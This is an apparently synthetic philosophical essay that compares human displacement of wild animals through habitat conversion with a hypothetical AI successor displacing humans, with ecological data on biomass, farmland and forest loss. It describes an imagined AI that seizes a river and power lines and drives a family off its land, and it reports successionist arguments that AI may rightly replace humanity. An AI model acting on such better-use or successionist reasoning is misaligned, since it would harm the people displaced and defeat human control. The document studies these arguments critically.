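# Human displacement of wild animals and the case for displacement by AI

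## The comparison between displaced animals and displaced humans

Human displacement of wild animals occurs when people turn wild land to their own use and the animals there lose their habitat or the resources they live on. Suppose, as a typical case, that a farmer drains forty hectares of reed marsh that he owns and no law protects. He cuts ditches, the water table drops, the reeds die back, and within two years the land grows wheat. Some animals die at once, such as the water voles that the excavator crushes in their burrows. The herons fly to the next marsh along the river, which already holds about as many herons as its fish can feed. The frogs survive the first summer but find no pools to spawn in, and within a few years they are gone. The farmer wanted wheat and had nothing against any of these animals. Asked to justify draining the marsh, he would probably say that the wheat feeds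 several hundred people and that the marsh had little use.

A century later, the farmer's great-grandchildren live on the same forty hectares, and an AI far more capable than any human wants the land for solar panels and computing halls. It diverts the river and takes over the power lines because it has worked out that the computing will be worth more than the wheat and the family's life there. It bears the family no ill will. Some of them die when the water stops, others leave for towns that have no room for them, and those who stay have no children. The neighbours are in the same position, and eventually everyone else is too.

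Most people find the first case ordinary and the second monstrous. Ecologists call what the farmer did habitat conversion, which means changing wild land to farmland, pasture, plantation, town, mine or road. People have converted a large part of the world's land, and ecologists have measured the harm to wildlife. Displacement is the effect on the inhabitants, who may die, move away or fail to reproduce. The newcomer in the second case is an AI successor, a hypothetical AI more capable than humans that would take over the resources humans now live on.

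One way to defend the two verdicts is to say that the family has higher moral status than the frogs. A being's moral status is how much, and in what way, it counts morally for its own sake. Smashing a tractor wrongs at most its owner, because the tractor has no moral status, while torturing a dog also wrongs the dog. Most people still think that a dog counts for less than a human being. But it is hard to say what gives the family its higher status. Intelligence is one possible answer, but the AI may be more intelligent than the family.

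The farmer's justification is an instance of the better-use argument, the claim that someone who would use a resource more valuably may take it from its present occupant. The argument goes back to the English philosopher John Locke, who wrote in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that land left wholly to nature is rightly called "wast". He held that God gave the world to the "Industrious and Rational", and that labour was their title to it. He first estimated that a cultivated acre produces ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying in common, then decided that a hundred times was closer, judging that a thousand acres of uncultivated America gave their inhabitants no more than ten acres gave a farmer in Devonshire. He counted wild animals only as goods, since he held "all inferior Creatures" to be the common property of mankind. But he required the first taker to leave "enough, and as good"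 for others, and he allowed nobody to seize what another person's labour had already improved. The better-use argument is cruder than Locke's because it keeps his comparison of yields without these limits.

### The comparison as a prediction

Most writers who compare humans facing AI with animals facing humans predict that a stronger AI will treat people as people treat animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a version of this prediction in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). The fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, as Cocke recounts in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (2026), and Bostrom feared that the fate of humans would come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way.

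Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave this comparison its usual name, the "gorilla problem". In his 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he imagined gorillas holding a meeting to discuss whether it had been a good idea for their ancestors to give rise to something cleverer, and deciding that it had been a terrible one. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) defines the problem as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. In the same passage, which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, Russell writes that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He treats the problem as one of power, asking how humans can stay in charge and assuming that they should want to. He has not become more optimistic about the answer, and the headline of a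 2026 article in The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, states his view.

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that anyone who wants to know how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people should start with how humans treat "their less intelligent animal cousins". He granted that the analogy is imperfect but defended it as the best archetype available for observation. Harari presents such futures as possibilities, but a hostile reviewer of the book in spiked (2016) took him to be certain of the outcome and attributed this to his being "an evangelical vegan". The reviewer was right, however, that Harari was thinking about animals.

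Three researchers at IBM have since proposed to make the human pattern into a test. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, would put a capable AI among weaker agents, for instance a household robot among simpler robots, and score its behaviour from 0 to 1 on four counts:

- how far it uses the weaker agents for its own goals
- how far it controls what they do
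- how much care it gives them without any return
- how much priority it gives to its own survival

To pass, the AI must score well above one half on use, control and self-preservation, and its care score must fall between a lower and an upper bound, so an AI of unlimited kindness would fail. The paper also claims that an AI that passed would recognize the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it, which is hard to reconcile with the scoring. The proposal is conceptual and gives no reason to expect that AI systems will develop the human pattern on their own.

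In the autumn of 2026 the comparison appeared in newspapers and campaign literature. Laidlaw's column for the Winnipeg Free Press, *AI, animals and us* (2026), called for people to re-evaluate "the ethos of humanity" before a "digitally superintelligent species" arrives. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), written by Lindsey Soffes for the American animal rights group Rise for Animals, gave a fuller version that combines two mechanisms. The first is imitation. AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of the idea that greater intelligence permits exploitation, and an AI that has absorbed this idea may apply it to humans. The second is indifference, which Soffes takes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Soares describes an AI that gathers power, uses up critical resources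 and leaves the world uninhabitable for people, without any ill will towards them. He thinks the underlying problem is that nobody knows how to make an AI care about humans at all.

Soffes concludes that humanity should begin by caring for animals. This conclusion has some support if imitation is the danger, but very little if Soares is right, because people who did not know how to make an AI care would be in just as much trouble even if they were all vegan. Soares's scenario is nonetheless closer to the draining of a marsh, where people displace the frogs without intending to use them, whereas the outcome Soffes fears most is "human farming", in which the AI breeds people and uses them.

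The blogger Mike Brock rejects the forecast in all these forms. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), he argues that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness and lets the speaker avoid explaining which capacities the machine would have and how those capacities would give it power over people who may oppose it. This is a fair complaint against anyone who infers dominance directly from greater intelligence. It applies less to Russell, who asks whether humans can keep control and does not conclude from the gorilla comparison that they will lose it.

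### The comparison as a moral claim

The other use of the comparison is to make a moral claim, which Brock's objection does not affect. The claim is that humans could not object if an AI did to them what they do to animals, either because the AI would be doing nothing wrong or because humans, having treated animals this way, would have no standing to complain. Because the claim is conditional, it could be true even if no AI successor ever exists.

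Either the forecast or the moral claim could be true without the other. The AI might drive the family off the farm and wrong them terribly. Or every AI ever built might be harmless, and the family might still be unable to explain why it was acceptable to drain the marsh but would not be acceptable to remove them. To explain this, they would need to find a difference between the two cases that justifies the two verdicts. Better evidence about how AI systems behave would not help them find it, nor would better safety engineering.

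Writers often move from the forecast to the moral claim without saying so. People fear that a stronger mind will treat them as they treat everything weaker, and Pink-Howitt (2026) writes in *Did He Who Made The Lamb Make Thee?* that this fear "is a confession". It is a confession only if the frightened person believes such treatment is wrong and has treated others that way. The gorillas at Russell's meeting are also afraid, but their fear is not a confession, because they have not destroyed other animals' habitats.

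In a passage quoted in the blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017), Harari asks whether people should begin to value computer programs above humans if the programs come to have superhuman intelligence and power. He then asks whether it would be acceptable for an AI to exploit and kill humans for its own purposes and, if not, why humans may do the same to pigs. He expects readers to say that an AI may not, and then to struggle to justify treating pigs that way. He uses the comparison to argue for treating animals better, and brings in AI so that readers imagine themselves in the animals' position.

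Harari's example of pigs does not settle the case of the marsh, because a pig farmer needs the pig, whereas the wheat farmer would have been happier if the frogs had never been there. A reader could accept everything Harari says about pigs and give up pork, but still eat bread made from wheat grown on drained land. Much of the writing that compares AI's treatment of humans with humans' treatment of animals is about farms and laboratories, and its conclusions need a further argument before they apply to animals that people merely displace.

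Vox's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* builds on the book *God, Human, Animal, Machine* by the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who found an inconsistency in the reasons people give for their own importance. For centuries people denied that animals were conscious because they thought animals lacked reason. Now that machines may come to reason better than people do, people reassure themselves that emotion, perception and the ability to feel are what count, though they share these with animals. Neither standard singles out humans, since machines may surpass them in intellect and many of the animals that people displace can also feel.

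One could avoid this problem by saying that full moral status requires both reason and feeling, so that the frog falls short on reason and an unfeeling machine on feeling. Requiring both is not obviously arbitrary, since a being that feels and reasons can suffer in ways that a being with only one of these capacities cannot. But this standard protects the family only against an AI without feelings. It gives them no advantage over an AI successor that surpasses them in both reason and feeling.

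### Those who want AI to succeed humans

Some people would welcome the AI. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel calls them AI successionists. They regard artificial intelligence as humanity's rightful heir and think restraining it is wrong, even if humans go extinct as a result. In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that humans would want it to replace them. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the symposium, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came.

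The guests wanted different things. Transhumanists hope to preserve some version of humanity through life extension, enhancement and eventually mind uploading. Others look forward to descendants that are no longer human at all. A researcher at a large AI company told Samuel that it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

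Faggella's own case is a version of the better-use argument, applied to consciousness instead of wheat. He says consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compares it to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He suggests that humans should let AI carry the flame if AI could carry it much further and have experiences of bliss and forms of value that humans cannot imagine.

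Similar views have circulated among technologists for about a decade. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The word comes from animal ethics, where it means an unjustified preference for one's own species. Page and Soffes both use it to attack that preference, Page on behalf of machines and Soffes on behalf of animals. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

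Faggella interviewed Martin Rees, a British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, for a podcast episode titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. In Faggella's summary, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build their own successors, and thinks the real tragedy would be squandering the chance of a far more diverse future, not losing the species. The title makes stepping aside depend on whether the machines are conscious, so even a very capable successor would have no claim to take our place if it experienced nothing.

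Successionists and the people who cite gorillas as a warning agree that a more capable AI might replace humans, but disagree about whether that would be a loss. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, is firmly among those who warn. Some people who work at AI companies are utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. Hendrycks argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

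Samuel objects to adding up value across different beings. She writes that a thing is always valuable to someone, not from some cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to themselves. If that is correct, Faggella cannot simply add up the bliss of future machines and weigh it against the people who would make way for them. But the marsh was valuable to the frogs in the same sense, and the farmer who drained it made much the same calculation. Anyone who answers Faggella in Samuel's way has to explain why the same objection does not apply to displacing animals.

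## How much of the wild humans have displaced

Draining one marsh is too small a change to show up in global statistics, but ecologists have tried to estimate the combined effect of many such decisions. They have estimated the total weight of the remaining wild animals, mapped the land people have taken, counted extinctions and, in a few places, calculated how many animals land clearing kills. Their results show an enormous loss, though hunting caused a large part of it.

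### The weight of wild mammals

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025) estimates that wild mammals had a biomass, or total weight, of about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domesticated mammals combined. The biomass of people and domesticated mammals has since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while that of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

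The press releases disagree about the size of that loss. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), from the Weizmann Institute of Science, where most of the team works, gives a fall of about 70% for all wild mammals, from 200 to 60 million tonnes. The journal's release, *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (Nature Asia, 2025), gives 70% for marine mammals only, as does the paper's abstract. According to Pinnock (2025), in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*, marine mammals fell from about 130 to 40 million tonnes and land mammals from about 50 to 20 million, a combined fall of about two-thirds. The institute's 70% is therefore a fair estimate from rounded numbers, although the abstract describes the fall for all wild mammals only as "more than 2-fold".

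About three-quarters of the lost biomass was in the sea, mainly because of hunting. Four species of large whale (blue, humpback, fin and sperm) once made up 80% of marine mammal biomass, and whalers with exploding harpoons had brought many populations close to collapse by the mid-twentieth century. Whalers wanted the whales themselves, whereas displacement affects animals that people have no use for, such as the wheat farmer's frogs. Most of the fall in wild mammal biomass since 1850 is therefore not evidence of displacement.

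On land the causes are harder to separate. Hunters killed bison for their hides and elephants for their ivory, and farmers then settled much of their range, so the herds could not return. In its 2019 global assessment, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES ranked changes in land use as the largest cause of damage to nature on land since 1970, and direct exploitation, such as fishing, as the largest at sea. The ranking doesn't cover earlier losses, but the biomass figures go back to a time when African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today.

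The figures for 1850 are rough. Pinnock reports that the team had historical population estimates for just 37 large land species out of about 6,400 known today. It assumed that the total weight of the smaller ones had stayed constant, which probably understates the decline. For whales, it used models based on whaling records.

Present-day figures are better but still contested. They come largely from a 2023 census by the same laboratory, *The global biomass of wild mammals*, which collected population estimates for 392 land species and used a statistical model for the rest. It puts marine mammals at 40 million tonnes, with a range of 20 to 80 million. Critics instead multiplied locally measured densities by the size of each species' range and got 55 million tonnes for 158 land species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that about 85%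 of that total came from ten large, closely monitored species, and that the method implied twenty eastern grey kangaroos for every person in Australia. Researchers tend to count animals where they are plentiful, so local densities are usually higher than the average across a species' range. The reply is persuasive, and the dispute makes little difference to the comparison with livestock, which would outweigh wild land mammals more than ten times over even on the critics' figure.

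The same laboratory also compared how much people and animals move. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) multiplied each group's biomass by the distance it travels in a year. The human total was about 4,000 gigatonne-kilometres, some forty times that of wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. Human walking alone is about six times the animal total. The animal estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, but even at their upper end the human total is far larger.

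However, cars and motorcycles account for about 65% of human movement, so the ratio reflects motorized travel more than displacement. The study also does not establish how much human disturbance has changed animal movement worldwide. In the sea, animals still account for far more biomass movement than people do, but their total has fallen by about 60% since 1850, mainly because of fishing and whaling.

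### The record before 1850

By 1850 people had been hunting large mammals for tens of thousands of years and farming for about ten thousand. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the total mass of wild land mammals at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. The total decline to the present is about 85%.

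Other estimates start much higher. Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, compared two published figures for plant-eating mammals near the end of the last ice age, about 200 million and 800 million tonnes. They trust the higher figure more because it fits the amount of methane, which grazing animals give off, found in air bubbles in ancient ice. As a check, they assumed ten tonnes of herbivores per square kilometre across 62 million square kilometres of open country and northern forest, and one tonne per square kilometre on poorer land, which gave a total of about 700 million tonnes. So the decline to the present could be anywhere from about 83% to more than 95%.

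The choice of baseline also affects how much the change looks like displacement. If the low estimates are right, people have greatly increased the total mass of mammals, as Our World in Data argues, by using fossil fuels, fertiliser and better crops to feed far more animals than wild land ever did. If the high estimates are right, today's livestock weigh only a little more than the wild herds once did, and cattle have more or less replaced bison and mammoths on grazing land. But hunting also complicates the early record, and researchers still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed to the disappearance of the largest species.

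### Land taken for farming

Land use measures displacement more directly than weight does, because it shows what people took and not just what is missing. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization counted 4.8 billion hectares of agricultural land in 2023, more than a third of all land. About 1.6 billion hectares of it was cropland (*Land statistics 2001–2023*, 2025). Our World in Data estimates that farming takes up 44% of the land that isn't glacier, desert or other barren ground.

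Grazing takes up two-thirds of farmland, and crops grown for animal feed bring livestock's share to about four-fifths. Only about half of all cropland, or a sixth of all farmland, grows food that people eat directly. The farmer who drained his marsh to grow wheat had a stronger justification than most, because much of the land people have taken from wild animals is now used for livestock.

Some farmland still supports wildlife, though. Wild herbivores live alongside herders' cattle in parts of East Africa, and an unploughed dry pasture can keep many of its birds and most of its insects. A single figure for farmland counts such a pasture together with a wheat field that retains almost nothing of the marsh it replaced.

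### Forest loss

Most yearly figures on habitat conversion concern forests, and they differ widely because they measure different things. UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, but forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025) gives the FAO's ten-year averages, and World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (2026) gives the satellite figures for 2025.

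| Measure | Million hectares a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deforestation, 2015–2025 | 10.9 | UN-REDD |
| New forest, 2015–2025 | 6.78 | UN-REDD |
| Net loss of forest, 2015–2025 | 4.12 | UN-REDD |
| Loss of tree cover from any cause, 2025 | 25.5 | World Resources Institute |
| Loss of tropical primary rainforest, 2025 | 4.3 | World Resources Institute |

Deforestation usually means the lasting conversion of forest to another use by people. Tree cover loss, which satellites detect, also includes losses from wildfires, storms and the harvesting of timber plantations, where the trees may soon grow back (Global Forest Watch, 2026). Fire accounted for 42% of the tree cover lost in 2025.

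The gross figure of 10.9 million hectares a year is the most useful for measuring displacement. The net figure subtracts new forest wherever it grows, but a young plantation in one country does not help monkeys that lost their forest in another. The gross rate has fallen from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s and may now be lower still. Shah (2026), in *World Lost More Than 7 Million Hectares of Forest in 2025*, reported a modest improvement on the year before. Nitnaware (2026), in *Global deforestation falls 15 per cent, but world remains off track*, took the figure from the latest Forest Declaration Assessment.

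These figures measure deforestation, so they would not include the farmer's forty hectares of drained marsh. They also leave out ploughed prairie.

### Species, ranges and population trends

Extinction is the best-known measure of harm to wildlife and probably the least useful for counting displaced animals. *Circling the drain* counts a little under 700 vertebrate species that have gone extinct or survive only in captivity after 520 years of records, about one in a hundred of the vertebrate species known to science. An extinction count rises only when the last member of a species dies, so it misses all the earlier deaths. Marine mammals, for example, lost about 70% of their total weight while only about 2% of their species died out. Extinction counts also miss many small invertebrate species that disappeared before anyone had described them.

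Maps of where species live measure displacement more directly. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* compared past and recent maps for several hundred land mammal species and found that they had lost on average nearly a third of their range between 1970 and 2015. About a fifth of the species had lost more than half. The maps do not show why a species disappeared from an area or how many animals used to live there.

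Across 73 sites in the Caatinga, a dry forest region of Brazil, *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* found that the combined body weight of the larger mammal species present had fallen by 77%, from about 390 kilograms at an average site to 90. The historical figure comes from a model of which species could have lived at each site. The totals count one body weight per species, so the decline reflects which species are missing, not the number of animals lost.

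WWF's *Living Planet Report 2024* gave an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2020 in the vertebrate populations it follows. This figure averages the changes in each population and does not measure the share of animals lost, though many people read it that way. Suppose that one population falls from 100 animals to 10 while another stays at 10,000. The index takes the geometric mean of the two changes, which gives a decline of 68%, though fewer than 1% of the animals have disappeared. A few collapsing populations can therefore greatly lower the average. Leung and colleagues' *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (2020) found that leaving out a small group of populations whose collapses were real, fewer than 3% of the total, turned a steep average decline into a slight increase.

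Biomass has the opposite fault, because it gives large animals nearly all the weight. Deer and boar make up almost half the biomass of wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data, while rodents and bats make up more than nine-tenths of wild mammals by number. The marsh, with its voles, herons and frogs, would barely affect the total. Mammal figures also leave out insects and other land arthropods, which weigh about ten times as much as wild mammals, according to *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*.

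### Animals killed by land clearing

*Impacts of Land Clearing on Australian Wildlife in Queensland* (2003), a report for WWF Australia by Cogger and colleagues, estimates that land clearing killed about 100 million native mammals, birds and reptiles a year in Queensland, about 89 million of them reptiles. The researchers multiplied the area of native vegetation cleared each year by published animal densities for that type of habitat, and assumed that nearly all of these animals die. Some die under the machines, and most of the others starve or get eaten by predators because the neighbouring bush is already full.

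In *The invisible harm* (2017), Finn and Stephens applied the approach to later clearing rates and estimated that clearing in Queensland and New South Wales kills more than 50 million mammals, birds and reptiles a year.

Both estimates depend on the densities and on the assumption about survival. If the surveys covered unusually rich patches of bush, as Greenspoon's group suspects of mammal surveys, the totals are too high, but they also leave out frogs, fish and all invertebrates. The order of magnitude is still hard to dispute. At only ten vertebrates per hectare, far below the Australian densities, 10.9 million hectares of deforestation would displace more than 100 million animals a year worldwide, without counting any grassland or marsh.

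A count of deaths also includes only the animals alive when the clearing starts. Most small animals would have died within a year or two anyway, but their young would have replaced them, and wheat leaves no room for the young. The lasting loss is all the later generations that are never born, and whether that is bad for anyone depends partly on whether such lives are worth living.

### Recoveries and land returned to the wild

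Some of the losses have slowed or reversed. Farmland shrank by about 2% between 2001 and 2023, because pasture fell by 150 million hectares while cropland grew by 78 million. Our World in Data's *Track how forests are changing around the world* shows that many countries in Europe and Asia have gained forest this century. Brazil's loss of primary forest from causes other than fire fell by 41% in 2025, to the lowest level on record, which the World Resources Institute links to stronger enforcement.

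Some of this land is not wild, however, because the FAO counts planted forest as forest. Turning old woodland into a timber plantation also converts habitat. Since 1990 the world has lost 324 million hectares of naturally regenerating forest, while the area of planted forest has grown.

Some wild animals have become more numerous or widespread. White-tailed deer have recovered in North America, some whale populations have grown since the ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, and more than a quarter of the mammals in the range study had expanded their range. A few animals have benefited from harm to others, such as wild boar, which gained when people drove out wolves, according to Scientific American.

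How complete a recovery looks depends on the date used for comparison. *Systematic review of global historical marine ecology* found that studies reporting declines used data going back on average to 1873, while studies reporting increases used data going back only to 1942. A population can be large compared with 1942 and still be a small fraction of its size before industrial hunting.

### How much regard animals receive

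The argument from the farmer's case to the AI's assumes that he was typical in giving the frogs no thought. The Australian evidence supports this assumption for individual animals. Finn and Stephens concluded that decisions about land clearing there either ignore the harm to animals or consider it only indirectly, through rules about vegetation and threatened species. A permit to clear bush in practice allows its holder to kill most of the animals there, but the person granting it doesn't have to estimate how many there are or how they will die.

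Planning rules elsewhere do give some animals a lot of attention. In England a builder needs a licence to destroy a pond used by great crested newts, while the common frog has no comparable protection. Many developers now pay for new ponds in other places instead of having to trap and move the newts. This scheme may well be better for the species, but it allows some of the newts on the building site to die.

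European law sometimes goes further. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a plan to fell a Swedish forest where moor frogs lived. The court ruled that the Habitats Directive's ban on deliberately killing protected animals can apply even when the purpose is forestry and the species is not in danger. The ban can therefore protect individual frogs from deaths that nobody wanted, but it covers only the species listed in the directive.

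Similarly, U.S. regulations under the Endangered Species Act have long defined harm to a listed animal to include habitat destruction that kills or injures it. The Supreme Court upheld that definition in 1995, but the federal wildlife agencies proposed to drop it in 2025.

Queensland has a rule of this kind for koalas. In parts of the state's south-east, a trained spotter must check for koalas before felling begins, and a tree with a koala in it can't be felled until the animal leaves. The rule doesn't delay felling for skinks or geckos, although reptiles made up almost nine-tenths of the deaths in the Queensland estimate.

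## The argument from consistency, premise by premise

Suppose someone approves of draining the marsh but objects when the AI takes the farm. A critic could challenge this pair of judgements with an argument in four steps:

1. Humans may convert wild land to their own use, although animals lose their homes and lives.
2. What makes this permissible is that the human use is better.
3. An AI successor could stand to humans as humans stand to animals in every respect that step 2 mentions.
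4. So the AI successor may displace humans.

The conclusion is only a permission. It does not imply that the AI ought to displace anyone, or that people ought to help it.

Even the permission follows only if step 2 is the whole justification, and people often leave out the part that everyone takes for granted. A surgeon explaining why she may cut a patient open will mention the tumour, and may not add that the patient agreed. The tumour would still not entitle her to operate on someone who had refused. If the farmer's justification has an unstated part, such as that only animals lived on the marsh, then having a better use for land would not by itself entitle an AI to take it from people.

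### How arguments from consistency work

The critic relies on the rule that people must judge like cases alike. Anyone who judges two cases differently must therefore identify a difference between them that justifies doing so. Looking for such a difference is a consistency test.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, used this rule to argue that some possible machines would have rights. Their first premise is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between the two must explain why. Their second is that there could be AIs with no such difference from human beings. They conclude that those AIs would deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings. The AIs they have in mind can reason and feel joy and suffering as people do.

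This no-relevant-difference argument does not specify which differences are relevant. A Kantian would look at the capacity to reason and a utilitarian at the capacity for pleasure and pain, and both could accept the conclusion because the imagined AI has both capacities. But Schwitzgebel and Garza do rule out some differences. They imagine a society in which some people, unknown to themselves and their friends, have artificial brains. If the truth came out, they argue, it would be cruel and mistaken to start treating these people as worth less. In their view, only psychological and social facts bear directly on moral status, so neither being made of silicon nor belonging to a particular species matters in itself.

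The argument about displacement is harder to make than Schwitzgebel and Garza's. They compare two beings that are alike, whereas the critic compares the farmer's relationship to the frogs with the AI's relationship to the family, and nobody thinks the family is much like the frogs. Even an AI with the same rights as the family would have no right to their land. It would need a further justification for taking the farm, which the better-use argument offers.

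A successful consistency argument also does not show which of the conflicting judgements is wrong. David Gunkel, who writes about robot rights, objected that the no-relevant-difference argument could just as easily be used to take rights away from people. If robots deserve no consideration, and some humans are like robots in every relevant respect, then those humans deserve none either. In *Gunkel's Criticism of the No-Relevant-Difference Argument for Robot Rights*, Schwitzgebel (2023) replied that people can be far more certain that at least some humans deserve substantial consideration than that no possible robot does, and that they should reason from the more secure judgement.

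The same choice arises with the marsh. Suppose that if the farmer may drain it, the AI may take the farm. Someone who is certain that the farmer may drain the marsh will conclude that the AI may take the family's farm, while someone who is certain that the AI may not take the farm will conclude that the farmer should have left the marsh alone.

Robert Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, made the point with a story about a man who enjoys swinging a baseball bat. A cow is standing in front of the only place where he can swing it, and doing so will smash the cow's skull. He likes the exercise and gets no pleasure from smashing the skull. Most people would probably tell him to exercise in some other way. Nozick asked what principle could forbid the swing and still allow people to kill animals for the extra pleasure of eating meat. A reader who cannot find one might give up meat, as Nozick thought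 Americans should, but might instead decide that swinging the bat is acceptable.

### Who accepts that humans may displace animals

The figures for farmland and lost forest show how much displacement people cause, but not what they think of it. Step 1 is a moral judgement, and people can be involved in a practice without making that judgement:

- The farmer takes part in draining the marsh, and so does the driver of the excavator.
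- A family in the city benefits when they eat the bread.
- A neighbour who knows about the herons and does nothing tolerates it.
- Anyone who thinks that the farmer did nothing wrong judges it right, in the sense of permissible.

The farmer might believe he is doing wrong and go ahead because he is in debt. The family in the city may never have heard of the marsh, and nearly everyone alive benefits from forests that people cleared centuries ago. The neighbour may disapprove but think a ban would only move the ploughing to a richer marsh abroad. Even the lack of a law against draining the marsh proves little, since the law allows many things most people consider wrong, such as lying to a friend.

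Only the person who thinks it was right to drain the marsh is committed to a principle that might also apply to the AI. The others may still share the blame. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that people who knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm their society's AIs are collectively responsible for the harm, and the same seems true of policies that harm animals. But people can be partly to blame for a practice without agreeing with it. A farmer who admits that he should have left the marsh alone may be called a hypocrite for saying that the AI should leave the farm alone, but he does not contradict himself.

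But many people seem to accept step 1. Kahane and Caviola write in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?* that most people think eating meat, experimenting on animals and hunting are permissible, and that many find this too obvious to need a justification. People who accept deliberately killing animals for food would probably not condemn a farmer who kills some while growing wheat.

Their judgement may be narrower than step 1, however. Someone might approve of draining a marsh for wheat but not for a golf course, or approve only while the herons have other marshes to go to. That person has to judge similar cases the same way, but an AI that eventually leaves humans nowhere to live is not obviously a similar case.

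### Other principles that would permit the farmer to drain the marsh

According to step 2, the farmer's use of the land is permissible because it is better. Few people believe this if it means that anyone with a better use for land may take it, because a skilled farmer could then seize an incompetent neighbour's fields.

One could limit the principle to land occupied by animals. Nozick discussed such a position, which he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows people to sacrifice animals when the total benefit is greater than the animals' loss, but forbids sacrificing human beings for the benefit of others. The farmer may then drain the marsh if the wheat does enough good, but the AI may not take the farm however much good the computing does. Nozick thought the position gave animals too little protection, but a person who holds it can consistently accept the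 better-use argument for marshes and reject it for farms.

The farmer might appeal to need instead, since people cannot grow enough food without displacing some animals. This appeal would not justify an AI that wanted more computing than it needed to keep running, or a farmer who drained a marsh to fatten cattle for people who already had plenty to eat. Even a farmer who needed the marsh would have to explain why his need came before that of the frogs, who needed it at least as much.

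He could explain it by saying that he has a higher moral status than the frogs. This explanation would help the AI only if the AI could have a higher status than persons. Persons are beings with the capacities usually thought to give full moral status, such as the capacity to act on reasons.

The farmer could instead say that humans may put humans first. In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this partiality, arguing that people who favour humans need only believe that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more to the universe. He asked whether people who use insecticide must claim that it is "simply better" for humans to flourish at the insects' expense. He thought they could not make sense of that claim, because there is no cosmic point of view from which it could be true. On this view, the farmer would not have to claim that wheat was a better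 use of the marsh than frogs.

Milburn (2017) reports in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* that Nozick later suggested every species might be entitled to favour its own members to some degree, and an AI might claim the same right for its own kind. But a right to give one's own kind more weight does not obviously include a right to evict everyone else. Parents may spend more on their own children than on the neighbours' children, but they may not take the neighbours' house to give their children a bigger garden.

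If partiality did allow the AI to take the farm, it would also allow the family to fight back. Williams thought that if clever visitors from space proposed to eat us, it would be "quite crazy" to debate their rights. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page, who called Musk a speciesist, would side with the humans.

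The long history of displacing animals does not show which of these principles people have been following. Nozick explained why in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by comparing two moral theories. Under the first, nobody may sacrifice a human being for anyone else's sake. Under the second, beings higher on a scale may sacrifice those below them but not their equals, and humans rank above animals but below some possible superior beings. Since humans have never met a superior being, the two theories give the same verdict on every case people have faced. A person could therefore have approved of every past displacement of animals without accepting a principle that allows an AI to displace humans.

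Experiments with invented cases can separate some of the principles. Kahane and Caviola told 918 people about a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless researchers developed a vaccine by infecting 10 healthy ones of the same species, who would die. Participants rated infecting the 10 from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs. About two-thirds said it could never be right to kill ten humans in this way, however many others it saved, and a quarter said the same about pigs. Many people evidently do not just add up benefits, even when only animals are involved.

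Kahane and Caviola then tested why participants judged humans and animals differently. They told participants about chimpanzees and severely impaired humans whose cognitive capacities were lower than the chimpanzees'. Killing ten to save a hundred got an average rating of 6.72 for the chimpanzees and 3.64 for the humans. In another experiment, participants objected more to sacrificing patients who had permanently lost the ability to feel anything than to sacrificing puppies. A preference for one's own species can explain these answers, but differences in intelligence or in the capacity to suffer cannot.

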